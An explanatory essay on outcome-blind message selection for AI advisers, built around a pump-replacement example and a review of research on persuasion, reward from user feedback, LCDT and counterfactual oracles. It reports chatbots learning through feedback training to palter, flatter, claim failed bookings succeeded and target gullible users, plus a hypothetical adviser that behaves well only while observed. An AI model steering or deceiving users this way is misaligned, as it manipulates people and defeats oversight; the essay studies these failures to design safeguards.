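# Outcome-Blind Message Selection for AI Advisers

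## What does it mean for an adviser to ignore how its listener will respond?

An AI adviser is an AI system that affects the world only through messages to people, who then make the decisions themselves. Such systems summarise résumés, explain legal clauses and recommend next steps, often using information that the user does not see. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) examines this setting. An adviser nearly always has more to say than the listener, the person who receives the message and decides, has time to hear, so it must leave things out, and what it omits can change the decision. Outcome-blind message selection is a proposed restriction to address this influence, under which the adviser may not choose what to say by predicting which decision the listener will then make. The proposal is part of a wider discussion in AI safety research about *corrigibility*, which roughly means that an AI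 system helps its users and keeps them in control.

Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, illustrates an adviser's influence with a human example. An ageing billionaire wants to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums to look through while he decides on his will. He doesn't have time to see them all. If the valet puts a few charming or unfortunate pictures of one nephew on top, this changes how the billionaire remembers that nephew and may change the will, even if every photo is genuine and the valet says nothing.

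Armstrong suggests that the valet bring a representative cross-section of the photographs or, better, ask the billionaire which criteria he wants to apply and bring a cross-section relevant to them. Both remedies have problems if the billionaire is more like a real person. He may claim to care only about kindness while the valet knows that he also values flattery. He may be going senile and want the decision his younger self would have made, but misremember what he was like. Or he may want to leave the money to a good charity but have only a vague idea of what makes one good, so the valet's choice of material shapes that idea as well as the bequest.

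### Why true messages can still steer

Forbidding the valet, or the AI, to state anything false would not rule out the valet's use of the albums. In the discussion under the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed asking the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation, and probing further if the reply does not fit its other answers. Armstrong answered that it is trivial to mislead a person with truthful replies. The valet could truthfully say that he is helping the billionaire to write his will as well as he can.

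Some experiments have measured how much less persuasive a chatbot becomes when it is told to be truthful. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate their belief in it from 0 to 100, before and after talking with a chatbot instructed to argue for it. With OpenAI's standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points. In a further study, the researchers told the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of plainly false claims in its case for the theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and belief rose by 4.55 points.

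So the instruction, a single line in the prompt, removed roughly two-thirds of the effect. Part of the drop came from the 15% or so of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all. A few false claims still slipped through, but they probably don't explain the remaining effect, because belief rose by 5.12 points even in the quarter of conversations with the instruction that had the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues think the model was *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

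In economists' models of "Bayesian persuasion", which *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) applies to AI, a sender decides what to reveal and a receiver updates their beliefs in response. Revealing part of the information often influences the receiver more than revealing all or none of it.

### The pump example

For example, a plant manager must decide whether to replace an ageing pump now or wait. The adviser has six true facts. Three favour replacing it: the pump vibrates more than it did in spring, a pump of the same model failed at another plant, and a breakdown would stop production. Three favour waiting: the pump passed its last inspection, a standby pump could carry part of the load, and a cheaper model comes out next year. The manager has time to hear only two of the six facts.

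The *admissible messages* are the messages an adviser may send on a question. Here, they are the (6 × 5) / 2 = 15 messages that state two of the six facts.

| Message | Number of messages | Probability that the manager replaces the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts for replacing | 3 | 0.9 |
| One fact for each side | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.5 |
| Two facts for waiting | 3 | 0.1 |

An adviser whose makers earn money on pumps might send a manager two facts that favor replacing the pump, while one whose makers care about this quarter's budget might send two that favor waiting. A fact-checker could find no fault with either message, but the probability that the manager replaces the pump is 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second.

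*Steering* means choosing among messages to bring about a particular decision by the listener, whatever the motive. An adviser that sends two facts favoring replacement because replacement is best for the plant is still steering.

The probabilities are assumptions of the example, and real listeners may be much harder to move. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. They found the chatbots more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. Those chatbots were not choosing from a fixed stock of facts, so the study does not estimate the probabilities in the pump example, but it is a reason not to treat a swing of 0.8 as typical.

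Requiring one fact from each side would work in this example, since it leaves only the nine balanced messages and the probability stays at 0.5. It works because the facts happen to split evenly and weigh the same. With five facts for replacing and one for waiting, or with one fact that outweighs all the others, a message with one fact from each side would mislead. Somebody then has to decide what a fair sample of the evidence is, which is the difficulty the valet had with the albums. Outcome-blind selection instead restricts what the choice of message may depend on.

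### Two degrees of blindness

Write p(m) for the adviser's forecast of the probability that the manager replaces the pump after message m. Suppose the adviser attaches a value a to replacement and a value b to waiting, and picks the message with the highest expected value:

V(m) = a · p(m) + b · (1 − p(m)) = b + (a − b) · p(m)

Since b is the same for every message, only the term (a − b) · p(m) affects the choice. The adviser sends one of the three messages with p = 0.9 if a is larger than b, and one of the three with p = 0.1 if a is smaller. An adviser with a slight preference for one decision therefore pushes the manager as far as one with a strong preference, as long as the rest of the score is the same for every message.

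*Outcome-blind selection* means choosing a message by a criterion that does not depend on the listener's predicted decision, so the term p(m) drops out of the score. For instance, the adviser might send the two facts that an experienced maintenance engineer would call most relevant to the state of the pump. If the 0.9 and the 0.1 in the adviser's forecast were swapped and nothing else changed, an outcome-blind adviser would send the same message.

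The manager may still end up at 0.9 if the two most relevant facts both favour replacing. An adviser that can predict the reaction to every message will determine the decision whichever message it sends, but the rule concerns the adviser's aim, not its effect. If it would have sent the same message under the opposite forecast, it was not aiming at anything in the manager's decision. Armstrong says of several related techniques that at best they turn the AI's manipulation into "a random walk rather than a goal directed process". A fixed criterion may fall slightly short of even that, because its effects can all push in the same direction. For example, a rule that always prefers the most recent fact could favour replacement at plant after plant, because news about old pumps is mostly bad, and these effects would add up even though no one aimed for them.

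*Listener-blind selection* is stricter than outcome-blind selection because it uses no predictions about the listener, not even whether they will understand the message. Suppose the manager came from the finance department. The adviser can report the vibration as a velocity in millimetres per second, or say that the pump shakes about twice as hard as in spring. An outcome-blind adviser may choose the plain wording because this manager will understand it, but a listener-blind adviser may use plain wording only if it does so for everybody. Choosing at random among the admissible messages satisfies both rules.

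The difference between listener-blind and outcome-blind rules matters because most people's idea of good advice involves *tailoring*, fitting a message to a particular listener's knowledge, needs or likely reaction. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative draft of standards for AI advisers, makes the threshold for raising a new consideration depend on the stakes and on how receptive the user is likely to be. It also tells the AI to hold back if the user would probably find the point preachy. A listener-blind rule forbids adjusting to the user in this way. Such tailoring is a borderline case under an outcome-blind rule, because being annoyed is not a decision, but predicting that someone will be receptive is close to predicting that they will change their mind.

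### Predicting, selecting and learning from responses

Outcome-blindness, as defined above, concerns whether an adviser uses predictions of listeners' responses when choosing its messages. This is easily confused with two other properties, whether the adviser can make such predictions and whether its training included listeners' actual responses.

A weather forecaster knows that a forecast of rain will keep people away from the beach, but issues it only because rain is likely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases an AI design on this distinction between predicting an effect and trying to cause it. The system would forecast what people do, including the effects of its own published answers, but it would not choose an answer to bring about those effects. An adviser can therefore know the three probabilities in the pump example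 and still be outcome-blind.

An adviser can come to select messages by their predicted effect on the listener without anyone intending it. Yudkowsky (2016), in *User maximization*, describes an AI that chooses its policy to maximise the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. If the AI can influence those instructions, its makers have told it to optimise the user. Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* adds that such a system will, by default, predict more success when it receives easier instructions. If the pump adviser is scored on how many of the manager's maintenance plans are completed without problems, it has a reason to select the two facts that favour waiting, because waiting is an easy plan to complete.

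Developers train a language model in part by giving its outputs a numerical score, the *reward*, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more frequent. The score can depend on what happens afterwards, such as whether the manager bought the pump. It can also depend on *approval*, a rating of the message by an overseer, who may be a person or another AI system. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, describes approval as how happy a person says they would be if the AI took a given action.

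An overseer who rates a message is also responding to it, so approval depends on more than the message itself. Bengio and colleagues make this complaint about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training by ratings, which they say rewards outputs for "downstream effects on evaluator preferences". If the manager gives the ratings, approval is a listener's response like any other. If a maintenance engineer gives them instead, the reward reflects the manager's decision only if the engineer has that decision in mind while rating.

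An adviser whose only source of reward is such an engineer is not necessarily outcome-blind. As *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains, very similar behaviour in training can come from quite different motivations, which can lead to different behaviour later. Suppose two advisers earned identical ratings from the engineer. One picks the facts it estimates to be most relevant. The other has somehow acquired a tendency to get pumps replaced, and has been sending the facts the engineer likes because good ratings keep it in service. The training record gives no way to tell them apart. Out in the plants, where no engineer reads the messages, the second adviser can start sending two facts for replacing every time. This argument shows only that such a case is possible, not how often it happens, but the possibility means that a rule about training does not by itself determine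 how the trained system chooses.

A system's messages can also be outcome-blind even if it contains a model trained only on listeners' responses. For example, a model could learn from thousands of managers' past decisions to forecast their future ones very accurately, while a separate program ranks the facts by relevance without using the forecast. And a system can steer listeners without any training on them, as in the experiment by Costello and colleagues, where an instruction in the prompt set the direction.

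### Why the rule appeals, and what it costs

The people most interested in this restriction want AI systems to leave decisions to the humans who oversee them. The natural rule is to forbid manipulation, but that requires defining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and distinguish it from legitimate influence.

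Whether the adviser in the pump example is manipulative depends on how manipulation is defined. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as influencing someone's decision by deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason. It is not clear that two true facts about a pump do this, since the manager can reason well about both. The "indifference" view in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) counts an influence as manipulative if it aims to be effective and is not explained by the aim of revealing reasons. On that view, the pump seller's adviser is plainly manipulative.

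Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that any definition of manipulation will be precise enough to build into an AI. People tend to call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" depending on whether they like it, and plain true information can change what a person wants. A list of forbidden techniques does not help much either. Armstrong grants that an AI could learn to avoid threats, trickery and emotional abuse, but sees little point in this if it can get the same result by subtler and more agreeable means.

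An outcome-blind rule avoids the dispute over where counsel ends and manipulation begins, because it depends on whether the predicted decision influenced the choice of message. Someone must still decide which messages are admissible and how the adviser should choose among them, but a maintenance engineer can help with those questions. Byrnes says that the approach "has a lot going for it" but rejects it on the ground that nobody explains something new and difficult well without caring whether the other person ends up understanding it. The objection clearly applies to a listener-blind rule. How far it also applies to an outcome-blind rule depends on whether an adviser can care about a person's understanding without caring about what they then want.

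Ignoring how the listener will respond can also lead to worse decisions, because an adviser can use a forecast of that response to help the listener. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studies when to show a decision-maker a piece of supporting information, and finds that the best policy shows it when the expected reduction in the person's error is large enough. On benchmark datasets, this policy did better than showing everything or showing nothing. An outcome-blind adviser cannot follow it, because it requires predicting how the person will decide with and without the information. If the manager is about to scrap a sound pump because they don't know one fact about the last inspection, an adviser free to use its forecast would include that fact. An outcome-blind adviser would include it only if its criterion happened to rank the inspection among the top two.

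## Do advisers rewarded for listeners' reactions learn to steer?

In the pump example, the adviser steers because it values one decision more than the other. Its makers could have given it that preference on purpose, but training might also produce one unintentionally if the reward depends on something listeners do, such as clicking a link, rating an answer or coming back the next day. It matters whether this happens in practice, because outcome-blind selection loses some useful advice.

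### Changing the users instead of predicting them

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) raised an early version of this worry about recommendation systems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They considered a system that a company scores on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The system can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. For instance, a news site that recommends inflammatory articles may keep its most extreme readers and drive away the moderate ones, which improves its predictions because the remaining audience is more uniform.

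Changing users increases reward only later, so researchers built tiny test problems to check whether a learner that receives only immediate reward would ignore the possibility. In one of them, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, and receives a penalty equal to the squared error. The intended answer is to predict zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number loses all its randomness in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average penalty on the second number and removes the entire variance of the first, so over several rounds it lowers the total penalty whenever that variance is above 0.25.

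An ordinary learning algorithm, which adjusts its predictions after each round, passed the test. The result changed when the researchers added *population-based training*, a common method that trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had drifted above 0.5 had made their own task easier by the time they were compared, so the method tended to copy them, even though no learner was ever rewarded for future rounds.

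In a second test, an agent played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move and received reward only for the current round. Defecting always earns more in the current round, but cooperating improves the next one. Some algorithms still learned to cooperate. Even Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed the tests.

The researchers then simulated a news recommender. With population-based training, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further, and the user base changed more for the same level of accuracy. The researchers programmed the simulated users' interests to shift with what they read, so the experiment is evidence only about the learners. The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moved each learner between parallel copies of its environment so that it would leave before it could benefit from changing its users.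 This worked in the small tests but not in the recommender.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* when a behaviour would raise the learner's score but the learner acts as if it would not. They warn that a harmless-looking change in the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive. They also prefer a system with no incentive to change people's preferences over one with an incentive to preserve them, because people should remain free to change their minds when they hear good arguments. Outcome-blind selection likewise gives an adviser no reason to keep the manager's opinion unchanged.

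### Training a chatbot on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models learn to steer users when trained on their approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. In each round, it talked to users played by a second language model, which gave each conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the first model to make approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations started from about 128,000 different prompts, lasted one or two turns, and covered four kinds of use.

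| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish the user already had, such as using drugs | Encouraging the wish and not discussing its consequences |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | Strong agreement, even with extreme opinions |
| Booking assistance | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claiming that the booking had succeeded, or talking the user out of it |
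| Action advice | A user who took a harmful action and enjoyed it in the short run | Omitting the drawbacks, so that more users took the action |

Before this training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some cases of action advice. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

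The first two rows describe flattery. The user already wants something or believes something, and the chatbot gains by going along with it. Action advice is steering in the strict sense, because the users in that setting do not know what to do, and their later ratings depend on what they decide. Write r₁ for the average rating from a user who takes the action, r₀ for the average rating from one who does not, and p(m) for the probability of taking it after message m. The expected rating is then

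r₀ + (r₁ − r₀) · p(m)

This is the pump adviser's score with ratings in place of the values a and b. Nobody told the chatbot to prefer either decision, but because r₁ was higher than r₀, training favoured whatever raised p(m). Leaving out true facts about the risks was one way to raise it, and the valet could change the will in the same way. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, because their simulated users reliably have a good time after doing something harmful. But the formula applies whenever people who make one decision give better ratings afterwards than people who make the other.

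### How the chatbot treated different users differently

Most people who ask a chatbot about their drug problem would probably not reward it for encouraging their drug use. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of simulated user. *Gameable* users rated harmful encouragement highly, and the others rated sound advice highly. The background text suggested that gameable users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

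When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at even smaller percentages. It also persisted when the background text did not describe the gameable users as gullible, so the chatbot could identify them from other cues.

A simplified calculation helps explain why such a small minority is enough. Suppose 98% of users prefer sound advice, 2% prefer encouragement of harmful behaviour, and each user rates the response they like 1 and the other 0. A chatbot that always gives sound advice averages 0.98, and one that always encourages harmful behaviour averages 0.02. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it likes averages 1. Changing its behaviour towards the 2% doesn't lower its ratings from the 98%, so nothing in these ratings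 would stop training from reaching that score.

The chatbot did this by tailoring its messages to the user, so a listener-blind rule would have prevented it. An outcome-blind rule that removes only the predicted *decision* from the choice of message would leave the flattery in place, because the therapy chatbot is rewarded for the user's approval whatever the user does next. To stop the flattery, the rule would also have to cover predicted ratings.

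### Which countermeasures failed

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm while keeping the benefits of user ratings. They first mixed standard safety data into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried four versions of this filter, with different instructions, a finer scale of harm, or the rejected conversations added as negative examples. The filters often helped, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering pushed the chatbot from lying towards steering. It stopped claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user will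 discover at the airport that a booking failed, but a remark about the weather may be true, and a user who stays at home because of it has no reason to complain.

Public tests often did not reveal the problem either. The chatbots' scores often stayed the same on a test for toxic language and on two benchmarks for *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. When 2% of users were gameable, the chatbots scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety data improved the chatbots' scores on these tests but did not much improve their behavior in the therapy setting.

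The researchers also let one model write its reasoning on a private scratchpad before answering. Its reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes after misreading facts about the user. The researchers do not conclude that the model intended to manipulate anyone, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

### What the simulations leave open

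No real person took part in these experiments, and a language model playing a gullible user may be easier to please than any human. The researchers reply that their main result needs only a small minority of users who reward bad advice. That seems plausible to me for flattery, since people like hearing that they are right. It is less clear for action advice, where the ratings must also depend on the decision.

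Paid annotators are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. It can still learn what works on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues point to a parallel experiment by Wen and others, in which training on real people's ratings led models to convince those people that wrong answers were right.

Longer conversations might increase the harm, but the evidence is limited. When Williams and colleagues extended the conversations to as many as ten turns, training became unstable and the harm did not grow much. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an adviser rewarded for approval in each round starts to encourage the listener to rely on it once the interaction is long enough.

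### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About six months after Williams and colleagues published their results, a commercial chatbot went wrong in a similar way. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered its users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

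The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is the company's early assessment, not an experimental result. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and brought in fresher data, and OpenAI did not report a test that separated the effects of these changes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed the problem on having "focused too much on short-term feedback".

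OpenAI's checks failed to detect the problem, much as the public benchmarks had in the simulations. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

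That last step resembles the population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. A company that compares candidate models by thumbs-up rates and usage, then releases the one that does best, selects for whatever effects on users raise those measures. This is true even if the company never trains the models on user ratings.

The episode is strong evidence that rewarding listeners' reactions can distort advice in a deployed system, but weaker evidence of steering. A flattering pump adviser would tell a manager who leans towards buying a new pump to buy one, and a manager who leans towards waiting to wait. This makes both managers more confident without favouring either decision. OpenAI published no figures on what users did after the model encouraged them.

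### Deference in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such effects in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They measured *situational disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation leads the user to a distorted view of reality, to value judgments that are not really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values.

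Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. They were much more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships and lifestyle. In some conversations, the assistant emphatically confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it passed definite moral judgment on absent people, or wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Conversations with the potential for disempowerment also became more common over time.

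A rate below one in a thousand can still amount to many conversations on a popular assistant. However, the study counts conversations that could mislead someone, whether or not they did. It also does not identify a cause. When a user copies out a message to an estranged sister, the assistant has chosen the words, but not necessarily to bring about a particular result. The upward trend could come from changes in the models or in the users. OpenAI said in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and a similar shift among Claude's users would raise the rate even if the model stayed the same.

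The simulations show how training on reactions can produce steering, and the GPT-4o update shows that a model trained this way can pass a large company's checks. It remains unknown whether any deployed assistant has learned to prefer particular decisions by its users. Finding out would require comparing models trained with and without user ratings, and following what people then decided.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

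In its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI promised not to allow their use for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found these "red line" principles unchanged.

OpenAI based the new version of its Model Spec on five values, which it set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

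None of this amounts to outcome-blindness. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells the model to consider "how the user might respond to relevant information" or to a chance to think more carefully. If a user would probably regret sending an angry email, the model can say so. OpenAI thus encourages the model to predict the user's reaction, but forbids it to treat that forecast "as a decision the user has already made". An outcome-blind adviser could not choose a fact because it expects the user to reconsider on hearing it.

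The same passage warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", the failure in the GPT-4o update. OpenAI also explained in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. That removes one motive for steering users, but it does not settle how a model should choose among true facts.

Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, with OpenAI's rules of action. A ban on using certain predictions when choosing words would be a rule of action, so it would fit OpenAI's approach more naturally than Anthropic's.

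Neither Anthropic's Constitution nor OpenAI's Model Spec guarantees how a model behaves. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the Constitution. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, cites that release as an example of a model not following its document. After withdrawing that version, OpenAI concluded that stating its goals was not enough and that it needed strong tests to back them up.

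## Can an adviser be designed to disregard the effect of its own words?

The Model Spec and Claude's Constitution describe how a model should treat people, but they do not change how it computes an answer. Some researchers have tried to change that computation so that a system chooses its answer as if the answer could not affect anyone. They developed these designs mostly for *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions, and in particular for forecasts, which can be checked against later events. The designs are less well suited to an adviser, because later events do not show which two facts about a pump it should have mentioned.

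### Removing the listener from the calculation

A *decision theory* is a rule for making choices based on beliefs and values. Under causal decision theory, a standard one, a system works out what each option would cause and takes the option with the best results. In the pump example, it would trace the effect of each message on the manager's decision, and of that decision on whether the pump is replaced.

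*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) proposes a variant of causal decision theory called *lonely* causal decision theory, or LCDT. Before comparing its options, a system using LCDT finds every causal path from its own choice to another agent's choice and cuts the last link. An adviser that prints a message for a manager would still expect to affect the printout, but it would treat the manager's decision as independent of what the printout contains. It would treat its own later choices the same way.

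The manager's decision still needs some probability. The system gets one by assuming in advance how likely it is to send each message, and averaging the manager's reaction over those messages. If all 15 are equally likely, the average is (3 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1) / 15 = 0.5, and the value of a message becomes

V(m) = b + (a − b) · 0.5

The right-hand side no longer depends on m. Other starting assumptions would replace 0.5 with a different number, but it would be the same number for every message. However much the adviser values a new pump, it gains nothing by steering the decision or by sending a helpful message rather than gibberish. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that such a system "cannot even ask a human to open a door". Adding a reward for good ratings from a maintenance engineer does not help, since the engineer is another agent and the system disregards its effect on the engineer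 too.

They accept this drawback to rule out deception, which they cannot define precisely, by ruling out something broader that includes it. One of their test problems resembles the adviser that behaves well only while an engineer reads its messages. A system cannot tell whether an overseer is watching. Misbehaving under observation earns 1 and ends the game, behaving well earns nothing and lets the game continue, and misbehaving unobserved earns 4. An ordinary planner may behave well for a while to get a chance at the larger reward. An LCDT system assumes that its behaviour has no effect on the overseer, so it has no reason to wait and misbehaves at once, while its developers can still see it.

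The system can also do useful work when its score doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. Suppose it scores 1 for making the same choice as a person who chooses separately, and that person picks one option three times out of four. LCDT picks that option, because its own choice doesn't affect the person's. A pump adviser could likewise send the pair of facts that an engineer, asked separately, would be most likely to mention. This criterion would be outcome-blind, but an adviser that imitates an engineer who favors new pumps will also steer people toward new pumps.

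Shimi and Hubinger want to imitate HCH, an idealised process more capable than one engineer. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of simulated copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. They admit that this process might be deceptive. Koen Holtman, who has designed similar systems, adds in a comment on the post that any error in the model of the person might grow as copies consult further copies.

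### Who counts as an agent

LCDT protects only the people whom the system's model labels as agents. The model might describe the manager as a mechanism, in which the eyes take in a number, worry rises and a hand signs an order. If none of these parts counts as an agent, the system cuts no causal links, and the term p(m) comes back in full. Shimi and Hubinger suggest that language models may already have a usable concept of an agent, because so much human writing depends on one. Another idea is to teach the system to apply the label as generously as people do. Holtman notes that a single variable in a learned model may cover a large part of the surroundings, including both people and conveyor belts, and somebody would have to separate them. He still expects rough labelling to suppress some kinds of manipulation.

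How blind the adviser is also depends on how the model divides up the manager. If one variable represents the whole manager, the adviser cannot consider even whether the manager understands the message, which makes the rule listener-blind. If the model separates understanding the message from making the decision, and labels only the decision, the adviser may still choose plain wording to help the manager understand. This is closer to an outcome-blind rule. But the manager's fears and beliefs also come before the decision, so an adviser that placed some value on the manager being worried about the pump could still try to cause that worry.

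Correct labels do not solve another problem, which Joe Collman pointed out in the same discussion. A system that cannot influence a person's choice can still change what the choice does, as if it had rewired two buttons before the person pressed one. Suppose the pump adviser also drafts the order form and predicts that the manager will tick option 1, as usual. It treats the tick as fixed, but can get its new pump by listing the purchase as option 1.

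Collman's other objection is that the system's model of the world contradicts itself. After burning someone's kite, an LCDT system would still predict that the person will steer the kite left as often as before. Holtman replies that the calculation would not break down, but it would include a person miming with a rope attached to nothing, and such bad predictions could lead to bad choices. Hubinger accepts the contradiction because it arises only when the system chooses an action, and the system can keep learning from an accurate model the rest of the time.

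Collman worries that a system indifferent to its effects on people would accept any amount of harm to them, so long as the harm came through their own choices, in exchange for a slight gain elsewhere. For example, if the pump adviser were rewarded slightly for brevity, it would leave out the warning to switch off the power before opening the casing.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even a forecaster that aims only for accuracy may need to be designed to disregard the effect of its words, because people act on forecasts. In *Recursive forecasting* (2026), a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Arun imagines several AI companies asking a system whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. The system forecasts that most will speed up. Each company reads this, concludes that it cannot risk slowing down alone, and speeds up. The forecast is accurate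 mainly because the companies read it, and a forecast of caution might have come true in the same way.

When more than one forecast would come true if published, a reward for accuracy can favour one over another. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Hudson and Treutlein, 2023) gives an example. If the oracle announces an 80% chance of some event, the chance becomes 80%, and if it announces 30%, the chance becomes 30%. A correct forecast of probability p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for the first forecast and 0.21 for the second. An oracle that minimises its error therefore announces 80%, which makes the event more than twice as likely than if it had announced 30%. Unlike the pump adviser's preference for one decision, this preference comes from predictability alone, and nobody designed it. Hudson and Treutlein worry about this preference in a powerful system, since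 the most predictable futures may be ones in which people are dead or under an AI's control.

### A forecaster whose answers sometimes go unread

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, deliberately assume the worst about an oracle. It is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of the answers open to it would persuade its users to set it free. Their *counterfactual oracle* is meant to be useful even so. (They also propose an oracle that may choose only from a short list of safe answers.)

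The users ask for the value of some measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle produces an answer o. Usually the oracle then shuts down with a reward of zero before the users read the answer. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure* happens and nobody ever reads the answer. Instead, an automated system records it, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. The oracle therefore gains no reward by influencing its readers, because it can be rewarded only for answers that nobody reads.

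The reward is

R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a *proper scoring rule*, a score whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is a common choice. The oracle's best answer is then the expected value of F given an erasure. That number does not depend on o, because after an erasure o reaches nobody.

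For example, suppose publishing a forecast x makes the outcome 2 + 0.5x, and the outcome is 2 if nobody reads a forecast. A forecaster rewarded for the accuracy of its published answers answers 4, because x = 2 + 0.5x when x is 4. A counterfactual oracle answers 2. When people read that answer, the outcome becomes 3, so the forecast is wrong by 1.

The counterfactual oracle still moved the outcome from 2 to 3, but that effect played no part in its choice of answer. Being wrong after publication can even be an advantage. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future dangers want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. If the pump has a 30% chance of failing when nobody reads the forecast, and almost none once the manager reads it and replaces the pump, the manager needs the 30% answer.

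Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was erased before anyone read it, the company earned its basic profit. Otherwise it earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast, so a company with a basic profit of 6 and a forecast of 6 earned 7.8. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. A forecaster rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have announced 10.5 for that company and been exactly right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. It would have raised the profit by 75%, compared with 30% for the counterfactual oracle.

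The oracle learns only from erasures. If one answer in a hundred goes unread, its developers need about a hundred questions for each piece of feedback, and each time somebody goes without the answer they asked for. The question must also be precise enough for an automated system to score, and the unread cases must be informative. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, the oracle learns nothing from an erasure unless somebody then gives the treatment. The design suits a forecast of when the pump will fail, but the pump adviser's choice between true facts meets none of these conditions, because there is no true value of F to wait for.

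Armstrong later offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles. In the announcement, *Contest*, he warns that the answer "might not even mean anything real to us", since it describes a world we don't live in.

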